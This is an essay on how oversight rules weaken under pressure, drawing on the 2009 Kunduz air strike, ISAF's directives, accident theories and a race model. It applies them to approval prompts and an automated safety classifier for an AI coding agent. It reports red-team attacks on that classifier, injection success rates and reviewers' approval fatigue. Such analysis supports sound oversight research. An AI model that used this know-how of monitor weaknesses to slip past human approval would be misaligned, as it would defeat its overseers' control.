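# How human oversight requirements drift under operational and competitive pressure

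## What an oversight requirement is and how it can change

An oversight requirement is a rule that a person must check an action, approve it, or be able to stop it, before or while it happens. Armies place such requirements on the use of force, so a unit may need a senior officer's consent before an aircraft drops a bomb. Companies that build AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) may require an agent to wait for its user's consent before it deletes a file. The strictest kind is a human-approval requirement, under which an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it.

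These requirements seldom stay as written. Soldiers under fire, tired reviewers and companies with fast rivals all have reasons to check less, and a disaster can give them reasons to check more. What weakens oversight requirements under such pressure, and what restores them? And what can we predict from the answer about rules that require a person to approve the actions of AI systems?

### Law, rules of engagement and approval authority

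The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, binds every party to a war and sets minimum rules for military force that no commander may relax. *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a case study from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the principles that govern attacks. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the military advantage.

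Armies usually set stricter requirements than the law does. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and how its members may use force. According to the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), they can be stricter than the law for reasons that have little to do with law, such as world opinion or the fear of escalation. Restrictive rules were once more typical of operations short of war, but the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) counts ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan until 2014, among the wartime operations that have since adopted them. Within the rules of engagement, a commander can issue a tactical directive on how troops are to use force, as ISAF's commander did in July 2009 to limit air strikes on homes.

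The legal scholar Marchant, in *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz*, treats rules of engagement and tactical directives as operational tools not intended as law. A commander who adds a restriction by order can therefore remove it by order without changing the law. Often, an AI company can likewise remove its own rule that an agent must ask before acting.

Approval authority is the rank or role that must consent to an action. The US rules divide supplementary measures into three groups: those that need approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, those that need approval from the commander of a whole region, and those that lower commanders may adopt themselves. Measures in the first two groups mostly permit weapons or tactics that are off limits until a senior person allows them. The third group contains only restrictions. Unless someone adopts a restriction, a commander may generally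 use any available weapon or tactic without asking.

Self-defence is exempt from this ladder of approvals. A unit commander always keeps the right to respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which means a threat of imminent force. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, "imminent" does "not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". An approval requirement provides less oversight when its emergency exception is broad.

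### One air strike and one command

On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and got them stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base commanded by Colonel Georg Klein. The European Court of Human Rights described the night's events in a 2021 judgment, excerpted by Rešlová in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*. Klein gave his own account to a parliamentary inquiry, recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll* (2010). He explained that in an air strike the commander decides what the strike should achieve and releases the weapons, while only a specially trained air controller talks to the pilots.

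Who had to approve an airstrike depended on the situation, according to the *Der Spiegel* article *Schießbefehl vom Roten Baron* (Demmer, Kurbjuweit and colleagues, 2009). The colonel could order a strike alone if his troops were in a fight or under acute threat. Otherwise, he had to involve ISAF headquarters in Kabul. If the strike put civilians at risk, only a NATO command in Brunssum, in the Netherlands, could approve it.

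At about 12.15 a.m. an American bomber found the tankers and sent back video. Klein rejected a proposal to bomb them immediately because he did not yet trust his picture of the scene. An informant reported that only insurgents were present. Klein could not speak to him directly, so an intelligence officer put the question to him through an interpreter at least seven times and got the same answer each time. The bomber left at 12.48 because it was short of fuel. Klein wanted aircraft overhead again, but by Marchant's account the Germans learned that they could have them only for "troops in contact", the code for soldiers in a fight. At about 1 a.m. Klein declared troops in contact, though none of his soldiers was fighting at the sandbank.

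Two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later. The pilots asked whether the threat was imminent and, twice, whether troops were in contact. Demmer and colleagues reported that the controller answered "confirmed". The pilots suggested a low pass to scatter the crowd, and Klein refused. At 1.49 the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs.

Villagers had come to the sandbank to collect fuel. Nobody ever established how many people died; the German government paid the families of 91. The federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in 2010. He found that Klein had believed only insurgents were there and that the strike was lawful. Any breach of ISAF's rules of engagement did not affect that conclusion, he found, because those rules protected civilians beyond what the law required. The parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2011 that Klein had partly violated the rules and should not have ordered the strike,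 though it found his decision understandable. The two findings are compatible because the inquiry applied ISAF's rules, which were stricter than the law the prosecutor applied.

The declaration at 1 a.m. brought the aircraft back and also moved the decision from Kabul or Brunssum to the colonel's own command post.

The AI case is much smaller in scale. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". Suppose a developer asks the agent to repair a failing test, and it proposes a command that deletes a folder of old results. The software shows the command and waits for the developer to approve it, refuse it, or choose not to be asked again. If the developer approves, the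 command runs immediately and may be impossible to undo.

An approval doesn't show how carefully anyone checked before giving it. This was true in Kunduz, where the pilots heard only "confirmed," and it is true at a keyboard, where the software records only a click.

Both arrangements put a human in the loop, which means a person must approve before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the action goes ahead by itself while a person watches and may stop it. The Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), counts both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control as forms of human oversight, and calls for agents that an operator can pause, redirect, stop and reverse at any point. On-the-loop oversight fails unless someone is watching, has time to act, and feels entitled to do so. The F-15 crews could have held off. One pilot told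 the other that "something doesn't feel right", but they reasoned that the controller had spoken of an imminent threat and might know more than they did. Ten years earlier over Kosovo, as Marchant recounts, pilots with similar doubts about a convoy at Djakovica suspended their attack until a slower aircraft had taken a closer look.

### Four ways a requirement weakens

The plainest way to change an oversight requirement is to change its text. Under the US rules, troops acting in self-defence must first observe a hostile act or hostile intent. Once the proper authority declares a group hostile, troops no longer have to judge its members' conduct this way in any later encounter, and may attack them on sight unless they are surrendering or incapacitated by wounds or sickness.

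Approval can also move to a lower rank. If the Secretary of Defense lets a regional commander approve some tactic, a person still has to approve it, but one who is closer to the fight and feels more of its pressure. The commander may also know the ground better, so delegation is not always a loss. With AI agents, approval can move below the lowest-ranking person, to a program.

People can interpret a requirement more loosely even when its wording stays the same. To order a strike without confirmation from headquarters, an ISAF officer had to affirm that his soldiers were in direct contact with the enemy. When ISAF command asked Klein over the radio what kind of contact his troops had, he replied "visual contact", according to anonymous NATO officials cited in The Local's *Sources say German officer violated protocol in deadly air strike* (2009). The same officials said that no ISAF unit was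 near the tankers. If they were right, Klein applied a phrase meant for soldiers under fire to officers looking at a screen.

Finally, the review can continue but become a formality. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that review has become a formality. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these requests early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls the cause approval fatigue. It is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence.

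A change to a requirement's text or a formal delegation leaves a document that an outsider can find and date. Loose interpretation and perfunctory review leave no such record until an inquiry or experiment exposes them, so a history based only on published rules will understate how far a requirement has changed. One kind of weakening can also lead to another, as when reviewers approve by reflex and their managers can then cite this as a reason to drop the review.

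### Pressure, drift and justified relaxation

Operational pressure comes from the task itself, through danger, tempo, workload and fear of failing. Klein's testimony gives many examples. An ambush that day had wounded three of his soldiers, one of them critically. Two of his companies were hours away and exhausted. ISAF headquarters and his regional superiors had ordered him to act against insurgents on the main roads, and he had warnings of attacks with stolen vehicles. He quoted a German army manual under which soldiers must remember that a failure to act can weigh on them more heavily than a mistaken action. Nobody had ruled out a second opinion, but he decided not to wake more of his staff for advice, partly because he expected nothing new from them and partly because they needed a few hours' sleep.

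A milder version of this occurs in office work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," but he still reviews by hand when his work touches other teams.

Competitive pressure comes from a rival who may gain by checking less. Anthropic reported that business customers who replaced the prompts with an automated check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). These customers may differ from others in ways that explain some of the gap. But a firm that believes the figure has a reason to drop the prompts, and so do its competitors. Competition can also reward care. In the same announcement, Anthropic advertised that none of 720 attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against its agent, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's Codex.

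Drift is cumulative change in an oversight requirement, or in how people follow it, that comes from operational or competitive pressure rather than from evidence about how much checking the action needs. Erosion is drift towards less checking, and restoration is the return of lost checking. Justified relaxation is a reduction in checking that measured reliability supports. Bengio and colleagues have justified relaxation in mind when they write that an agent's autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default".

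The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, as Anthropic's decision of August 2026 shows. The company stopped requiring approval of each command by default in new sessions on its individual and team plans. A program called a classifier now checks each command and blocks those it judges risky, and the approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the experiment, the classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 143. Combining the two would have stopped only six more than the classifier alone, for a total of 943. Outside testers at Apollo Research then attacked the classifier, and its miss rate on their attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These results are better evidence for loosening a rule than most armies have had when they loosened theirs.

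Yet the same announcement can be read as evidence that oversight had eroded. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, so practice had changed well before the default did. Anthropic also set a low bar by asking whether the classifier was as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, whose attention had already been dulled by habit. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic did not report how an attentive person would do with a tenth as many prompts. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single commands. People turn down plans for many harmless reasons, but the gap suggests that they do pay attention when a question seems worth their time.

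For routine commands the evidence still favours the change, and Anthropic continues to recommend human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But people inside an organisation would have trouble telling which process they were in. The people under pressure also choose what to measure and which baseline to use, and by the time they measure, the check they propose to drop may really have become useless.

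Klein also had evidence, since his informant had proved reliable a few days earlier and the man's descriptions matched the video. NATO's investigators nonetheless judged a single human source "inadequate" for such a complex target, in a classified report that Marchant quotes from press leaks. The informant's success in finding insurgents did not show that he would notice, or mention, the villagers among them.

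An outsider can at least ask what the organisation measured before it changed the rule, whether any result would have made it keep the old one, and whether the checking would come back if reliability fell. Claude Code has a built-in way to bring checking back within each session, but Anthropic's published figures cannot show whether the company would ever restore the old default for everyone.

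## Theories of why checks erode and why they return

Accident investigators often find that staff had long since stopped following a sound safety rule. Researchers have explained this in several ways, mostly from cases outside AI, such as friendly fire over Iraq and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In a later model, rival AI developers knowingly cut safety to finish first. The explanations differ on who loosens a check and whether they realise they are adding risk, so they imply different remedies.

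### When practice leaves the written rule

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the rules then in force required a pilot who met an unidentified aircraft in the no-fly zone to report it to a commander aboard an AWACS (a radar plane that directs other aircraft) and wait for the commander's approval to fire missiles. The head of the operation had deliberately made the rules conservative to slow down any confrontation. The lead pilot made one visual pass, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and fired before the airborne commander had time to act.

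The a procedure for handing aircraft over between AWACS controllers had also lapsed. One controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them over at the boundary to another, who handled aircraft inside it. Crews routinely skipped this step for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed just inside the boundary and two handovers per trip seemed wasteful. That day the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The controller responsible for it did not know they were there, and nobody warned the F-15s.

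Snook, a US Army officer who wrote a book about the shootdown, called this process practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It depends on how tightly an organisation's groups are coupled, meaning how quickly and strongly one group's actions affect another's. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a Norwegian survey of accident theories, describes the sequence. Designers write rules for the dangerous moments when every group depends on the others. Staff follow them at first, but on most days the groups barely affect one another and the rules seem needlessly strict, so each group adapts them to its own task. This arrangement is fairly stable, but it fails on the unusual day when the groups suddenly depend on each other again and their separate habits conflict.

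Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, stresses Snook's point that members of each group assume everyone outside it still follows the original rules. The commander of the Iraq operation made this kind of mistake. He flew F-16s, saw helicopter schedules in the F-16 pilots' briefings and assumed that every squadron received them. But the head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get them, and the F-15 pilots had none.

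Practical drift explains the missing handover better than it explains the pilot's haste to fire. Snook blamed a faulty computer terminal for the missing handover, but Leveson and colleagues answer that crews left helicopters with the en-route controller even when the two controllers sat side by side. If they are right, the cause was habit, which fits Snook's general theory better than a faulty terminal does. The pilot may have hurried because F-16s were about to enter the zone and might have taken the credit for a kill. Briefings had also simplified the rules, and some pilots believed that they could decide alone when a threat was imminent, much as Colonel Klein did at Kunduz. The pilots gave evidence while under investigation for negligent homicide, and their accounts changed within a week, so we can't say which of these factors mattered most.

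In practical drift, a written rule stays the same while practice differs from group to group without senior people knowing. Drift is not inevitable. SINTEF summarises a 1998 study by Bourrier, who compared maintenance work at two French and two American nuclear power plants. At one French plant, maintenance crews could not reach the people with authority to revise procedures, so they could not both follow the procedures and finish the job. They worked out their own rules, such as looser tolerances, and kept them in personal notebooks that they shared with trainees. Workers at both American plants followed the procedures strictly and took each unexpected difficulty to someone who could change the order. At Diablo Canyon that person was an engineer, and at North Anna it was a foreman with the authority and the time.

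Four plants are a small sample, and Diablo Canyon's staffing made it very expensive to run. Still, the comparison suggests that people keep to a rule longer when they can get it changed quickly.

### When the standard itself moves

An organisation can also loosen a check while following all its procedures. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas in a booster rocket. The design goal was that no seal should ever fail. Yet O-rings were damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, according to the essay *Rasmussen and practical drift*, and managers had signed waivers that let the flights continue.

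In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Vaughan argued that the decision to launch Challenger was a mistake rather than misconduct. The official commission and the press had concluded that managers knowingly overrode their engineers to keep to a schedule, according to Psych Safety's digest of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Each time the seals came back damaged, engineers reported it, reviewed the evidence and tried a fix, such as a heat-resistant putty, and managers formally accepted the remaining risk. The fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. At the next review, people compared the new damage with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, so the standard slipped a little with each flight. Vaughan called this the normalization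 of deviance. Before the last launch, engineers warned about the cold, but they did not have enough data to persuade managers who had accepted seal damage many times before.

An auditor who checked only whether people followed the rules would have caught the skipped handovers on the AWACS but found little wrong at NASA. To detect normalization of deviance, the auditor has to compare the current standard with the original. The records needed for this usually exist because officials sign off on each change.

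NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam from the fuel tank damaged its heat shield. The design did not allow for foam loss, but it had happened on earlier flights and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. An accident may restore attention to the part that failed without changing how an organisation treats warnings about other parts.

### Cost, workload and the edge of safe operation

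Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, focused more on the pressures on people at work than on any particular rule. He pictured a workplace as a space with three edges. The firm goes broke past the first, the workload becomes unbearable past the second, and the work stops being safe past the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Managers favour variations that save money, and workers favour those that save effort. Both preferences push in the same direction, so the variations add up to a steady migration towards the edge of safe operation. People notice cost and tiredness every day, but they may not notice the safety edge until they have crossed it.

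Backup safeguards can speed up the erosion of checks. If several checks protect against the same accident, skipping one has no visible effect, and whoever skips it cannot tell whether colleagues elsewhere have skipped theirs. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People working on cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and harbour design had each tried to run their own part cheaply, and their decisions together created the conditions for the accident. A person who approves an AI agent's commands while knowing that an automated check also runs is in a similar position.

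Rasmussen's theory does not depend on a lucky run or isolated groups. It predicts that checking will weaken when budgets tighten or workloads rise, even if the accident record stays the same, which researchers could test. The Black Hawk case fits this theory too, because defence budgets were shrinking while missions multiplied, and the AWACS crew had done one simulator session together instead of the required two. It is therefore hard to tell the theories apart from one accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a computer simulation, reproduced the migration from the pressures he described. This is evidence that the theory is coherent, but not that real organisations behave this way.

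Rasmussen distrusted two popular remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. When engineers widen a margin, people adapt and use it up. Campaigns counter the pressure to reduce cost and effort, but only for as long as someone keeps them going. He thought it more promising to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

### Rivals who cut safety knowingly

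*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI in which no team misjudges the danger. Each of *n* teams has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

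The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and a win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now riskier by *ε*. Gain and loss balance when

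*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

The teams choose complete safety if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*, where *e* is their enmity and *n* is the number of teams. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*). With *µ* = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), that chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to zero.

Risk usually rises as teams learn more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero when teams know no one's capability, 33% when each knows only its own and 42% when each knows everyone's. In the last case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. When enmity and *µ* are both low, however, risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Extra teams usually add risk, but they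 reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

This does not contradict the accident researchers, who want people to know more about hazards, because the information that does harm in the model is about rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues expect a ratchet in a race that takes time, with each team trimming its precautions slightly in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. From outside, this could look just like Rasmussen's migration. One difference is that checks in a race should loosen soon after a rival catches up or loosens its own. Another is that members of a racing team could admit in private that the check they dropped was worth having, whereas NASA's managers thought the risk they had accepted really was acceptable.

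The model assumes that safety always costs speed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. The model also doesn't show precautions recovering after they erode, because the game ends with the first powerful AI, whether or not that AI succeeds. Precautions increase only if someone changes the conditions, for instance by merging teams, sharing technology to reduce enmity, or agreeing on limits.

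### An illustration: one review, lost in two ways

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a person reviews each action of an AI agent before it goes ahead. A review that costs *c* is worth keeping if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches and *L* is the loss from a harmful action that gets through. Let *p* be 1/1,000, *d* be 0.5 and *L* be $10,000. Each review then prevents an average loss of $5. If it costs $2, the team should keep it.

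The team has to estimate *p*, though. Suppose it starts from the right figure, held with the weight of 1,000 past cases of which one was harmful, and then sees 1,500 harmless actions in a row. Its estimate falls to 1/2,500, and the review now seems worth only the $2 it costs. After a few more days without harm, the team will drop it. The agent is as dangerous as before, and the team made no error of reasoning. It was only mildly lucky, since the chance of 1,500 harmless actions in a row is 0.999 to the power of 1,500, or about 22%. Dropping the review raises the team's average loss per action from $7 ($2 for the review and $5 for the harm it missed) to $10.

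Now suppose a team still estimates *p* correctly but has a rival that works without reviews. The delay from each review loses the team $4 of business, so *c* rises to $6. The review still prevents only $5 of harm, so the team drops it, knowing the risk.

The lucky team needs better evidence, which it could get by pooling records with other teams. If ten such teams did this, the chance that all 15,000 actions would be harmless is about 3 in 10 million, so the pooled estimate would rarely be so far wrong. The team could also learn from an accident, but only after harm had been done. One harmful action among the next 1,000 would raise its estimate to 2 in 3,500, and the review would then seem worth $2.86, enough for the team to restore it.

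None of this helps the racing team, whose estimate was right all along. An accident would bring its reviews back only if the shock pushed its estimate above 1 in 833. That is higher than the true value, so the reviews would stop again once the estimate settled. A rule that binds both firms would help. The $4 was business moving from one firm to the other. If both must review, neither loses that business, and the cost returns to $2. A penalty of slightly more than $2,000 for each harmful action that gets through would also be enough. A joint rule would bind the lucky team too, but its members would think the rule pointless, and practical drift begins with that belief.

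A review can also fail because *d* is low. With *d* at 0.17, the rate Anthropic's testers managed early in a session, the review in this example prevents $1.70 of harm. A team that can't improve the review would be right to drop it.

### Is drift visible only afterwards?

Critics object that people call a change "drift" only after something has gone wrong. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, argued that people may depart from procedure as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. Erik Hollnagel wrote that when people vary how they work, the normal result is "a drift to success", as they learn to handle uncertainty. An investigator who works backwards from an accident will find broken rules, because people break rules everywhere, and may mistake those violations for causes. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified more than 130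 mistakes, but nobody examined a day without an accident in the same way, so we don't know how unusual that number was.

This is a serious objection to any theory built on a few famous accidents, as most of these theories are. It has less force where people had set a standard beforehand. NASA's engineers knew before the explosion that seal damage exceeded what the design allowed. In Iraq, helicopter pilots had complained six months before the shootdown that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and people at a safety meeting had discussed close calls a week before it. But hindsight also affects this evidence, because complaints that come to nothing are soon forgotten.

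Dekker kept working on the idea, and in *Drifting into failure* (2013) he and Pruchnicki compared theories of how unrecognised risk builds up before accidents. The best answer to the objection is to study checking where no accident has happened. Bourrier did this by observing ordinary work at nuclear plants, and Anthropic did it by planting dangerous commands among harmless ones. In a master's thesis at Lund University, Schaap developed a way to use interviews with the staff who are changing a process to plot where it is heading.

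The objection is also weaker if drift is defined by its cause rather than its outcome, because one can ask why a team is dropping a review on the day it does so. A check may erode for years without harm, and an accident may happen even though relaxing a check was justified.

### Who loosens, when, and what restores

| Theory | Who loosens the check | When | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical drift | People doing the work, each group in its own way | In quiet periods, when groups seldom depend on each other | An accident, after which managers tend to overtighten the rules |
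| Normalization of deviance | Engineers and managers, by formal decision | After each warning that passes without disaster | An accident, or a comparison with the original standard |
| Migration to the boundary | Everyone, through small savings | When money or time is short, above all where a backup exists | Visible limits, or constant counter-pressure |
| Race model | Whoever sets policy | When a rival is close or cuts its own checks | A binding agreement, a merger or less enmity |

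The theories differ most in what they predict after a disaster. Snook expected managers to write stricter rules than the work needs, and he thought that the tighter the rules, the further practice could later drift from them. He therefore expected restored checks to erode again. If competition caused the original erosion, stricter rules at one firm would erode even sooner unless its rivals adopted them too.

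None of the theories deals well with a senior leader who openly loosens a rule because the people who must follow it say it is getting them killed. Rasmussen's comes closest, but he described people yielding to pressures of cost and effort without noticing. In Afghanistan, commanders wrote their restrictions on force into tactical directives and revised them under their own names, while soldiers and politicians argued publicly about the danger.

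## How the rules changed in Afghanistan, 2005 to 2020

From 2005 to 2013, the international forces in Afghanistan tightened their rules on air strikes and house searches in several steps, mostly by tactical directive. The Trump administration loosened the rules on air strikes in 2017. American strikes became rarer in 2020, after the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban. For much of this period, the foreign troops were fighting a counterinsurgency, in which both sides seek the support of the population the insurgents live among, so a strike that killed fighters could still set back the war effort if it also killed civilians.

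| Date | Who made the change | What prompted it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | International forces | Public complaints by President Karzai | "Karzai 12" rules for approving operations |
| 2007 | General McNeill | Growing harm to civilians | Formal damage estimates; alternatives preferred to bombing civilian buildings |
| Late 2008 | General McKiernan | Azizabad air strike, August 2008 | No strikes on homes or mosques unless needed to protect troops |
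| July 2009 | General McChrystal | Bala Baluk air strike, May 2009 | Strikes on homes only in self-defence or under a few classified conditions |
| August 2010 | General Petraeus | Complaints from troops and Congress | No strikes unless the approving commander determines that no civilians are present, with two exceptions; no extra restrictions by subordinates |
| November 2011 | General Allen | Arrival of a new commander | People and buildings presumed civilian; every allegation of harm investigated |
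| February 2013 | President Karzai, with General Dunford's support | Air strike in Konar province | No Afghan requests for foreign air support in residential areas |
| 2017 | Trump administration | Wish to put more pressure on the Taliban | Strikes no longer dependent on contact with the enemy |
| 2020 | US government | Agreement with the Taliban | Fewer American strikes |

### Early rules that failed

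In 2005, Afghan President Hamid Karzai first publicly asked ISAF to reduce civilian casualties. The "Karzai 12", a set of rules for approving operations, dates from the same year. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study from the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned division, mentions these rules without listing them and counts them among the measures that failed to reduce the worst incidents.

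General Dan McNeill's 2007 directive was more specific. *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) summarises it in a list of ISAF's reforms. The directive required commanders to make a formal estimate of the likely damage and get approval before bombing or shelling a place ahead of an assault. It also discouraged air strikes on civilian buildings unless a unit had no other way to accomplish its mission. That exception was broad, since the officer who wanted the strike could usually argue that the mission needed it.

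On 22 August 2008 a patrol went to the village of Azizabad, in western Afghanistan, after a local contractor for the US forces told them that a rival contractor was Taliban. The rival's armed men ambushed the patrol, which fought for 20 to 30 minutes before calling for air support. The strikes killed between 78 and 92 civilians, according to the United Nations and Afghanistan's human rights commission. For weeks American officials insisted that no more than five had died, and they ordered a fuller investigation only after a video showed many dead women and children. Karzai's chief of staff later called Azizabad a turning point.

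In September 2008, General David McKiernan, then the commander of ISAF, told reporters that his troops could not become an enemy of the people (Garamone, 2008, *Directive Aimed at Minimizing Civilian Casualties*). By December he had barred strikes on homes, mosques and other sensitive sites unless they were necessary to protect the force. His stated aim was to keep the support of the Afghan people (NATO, 2009). But Kolenda and colleagues found that by mid-2009 neither his directive nor McNeill's had noticeably reduced harm to civilians.

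One likely reason is that the restrictions were weakest for the strikes most likely to kill civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes* found that planned strikes had rarely killed civilians and apparently killed none in 2008. The deaths came from unplanned strikes, typically in support of troops in contact, which skipped many of the checks required for planned strikes. McKiernan's exception for protecting the force covered many of these unplanned strikes.

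The exception can't be the whole explanation, because McChrystal kept a similar one in 2009 and civilian harm then fell. Before 2009, troops often learned about civilian casualties only from a military lawyer's briefing on the law and the rules of engagement. ISAF also had no reliable count of the civilians it killed. Several officers told Kolenda and colleagues that too few soldiers were on the ground before reinforcements arrived in 2009 and 2010, so units in trouble depended on aircraft.

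### McChrystal's directive of July 2009

On 4 May 2009, aircraft supporting coalition and Afghan troops in a firefight killed many civilians at Bala Baluk, in Farah province. JCOA considers this strike the impetus for the major reforms. That month the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, asked McKiernan to resign, saying the war needed "fresh thinking". His replacement, General Stanley McChrystal, had spent years running the special operations command that hunted terrorist leaders, so he was not known for being reluctant to use force.

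McChrystal issued his directive on 2 July. The released text, reprinted by the ICRC, allowed bombing and shelling of residential compounds only "under very limited and prescribed conditions", which the military kept secret. Afghan forces were to carry out any entry into an Afghan house. ISAF soldiers could enter or fire on a mosque only in self-defence. Commanders could still defend their troops if they had no other effective option. Garamone (2009), in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, gave the example of Taliban fighters taking cover in a compound. A unit could break off the fight and wait for them to come out instead of calling for an air strike.

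McChrystal gave a military reason for restraint. He wrote that the Taliban could not defeat ISAF on the battlefield, "but we can defeat ourselves" by turning the population against the foreign troops. He acknowledged that restraint would put soldiers at risk but argued that an alienated population would put them at greater risk.

Officials said at the time that the directive did not depart from past practice, and its text supports their claim to a surprising degree. McKiernan had already barred most strikes on homes. Kolenda and colleagues say McChrystal's version went only "a little further", and they attribute the better results mainly to changes in leadership, training and data.

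### How ISAF made the restrictions work

McKiernan had set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in August 2008 to collect reports of civilians whom ISAF had killed or injured. Reliable numbers were available only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, once units had reporting procedures and headquarters had staff to handle the reports. In 2011 Petraeus expanded the cell into a Civilian Casualty Mitigation Team that also analysed the data, recommended changes and dealt with outside organisations.

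Some of this analysis changed the rules directly. A 2010 study found that troops most often harmed civilians because they mistook them for fighters, usually after judging that someone showed hostile intent. General John Allen, who succeeded Petraeus in 2011, said investigators had found that the victims were often doing ordinary things that observers had assumed were hostile. The text of his directive released by ISAF (2011) required troops to presume that every Afghan was a civilian and every compound a civilian structure until it was apparent that they were not. In another study, aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases that ground investigators later confirmed. Allen ordered ground assessments wherever a strike might have hurt anyone, unless going there would put his troops at greater risk.

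American units preparing for Afghanistan also began working through real incidents in training and practising what to do when a car failed to stop at a checkpoint. Soldiers relied less on written warnings, which many Afghans could not read, and more on signals that drivers would recognise.

The people Kolenda and colleagues interviewed most often named leadership as the critical factor. McChrystal explained his directive to soldiers at "town hall" meetings, and civilian harm became an item in the morning briefing, so subordinates could expect the commander to ask about a bad strike the next day. These accounts call for some caution because the interviewees included several of the generals concerned, and Kolenda had helped McChrystal plan the reforms. Tens of thousands of extra soldiers also arrived during the same period, which may have reduced the need for air support. But JCOA, which had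 studied casualties in several wars, also credited leadership, tracking and training.

The number of night raids on Afghan homes rose about fivefold between early 2009 and the end of 2010, although McChrystal restricted them in January 2010. He called the raids "the single greatest irritant" to Afghans, according to DVIDS's *Command Issues New Rules for Night Raids in Afghanistan*. Under the new rules, commanders had to consider every other feasible option first, and Afghans were to lead wherever possible.

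### Courageous restraint and resistance from below

ISAF now asked soldiers for what it called "courageous restraint", the willingness to accept more danger themselves to spare civilians. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) defends the idea and describes the trouble commanders had winning support for it. Felter had led the ISAF team that explained it to units in the field.

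In January 2010, a crowd in Garmsir, Helmand province, threw rocks and bricks at a line of Marines because they believed Americans had defaced a Koran. Several Marines suffered concussions. The rules of engagement allowed them to respond with more force, but they held back until word spread that the Taliban had planted the rumour. In the following months, the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding buried bombs, largely because local people told it where they were. One battalion's experience doesn't prove that restraint led to the tips, but its commanders thought good relations with local people were their best protection.

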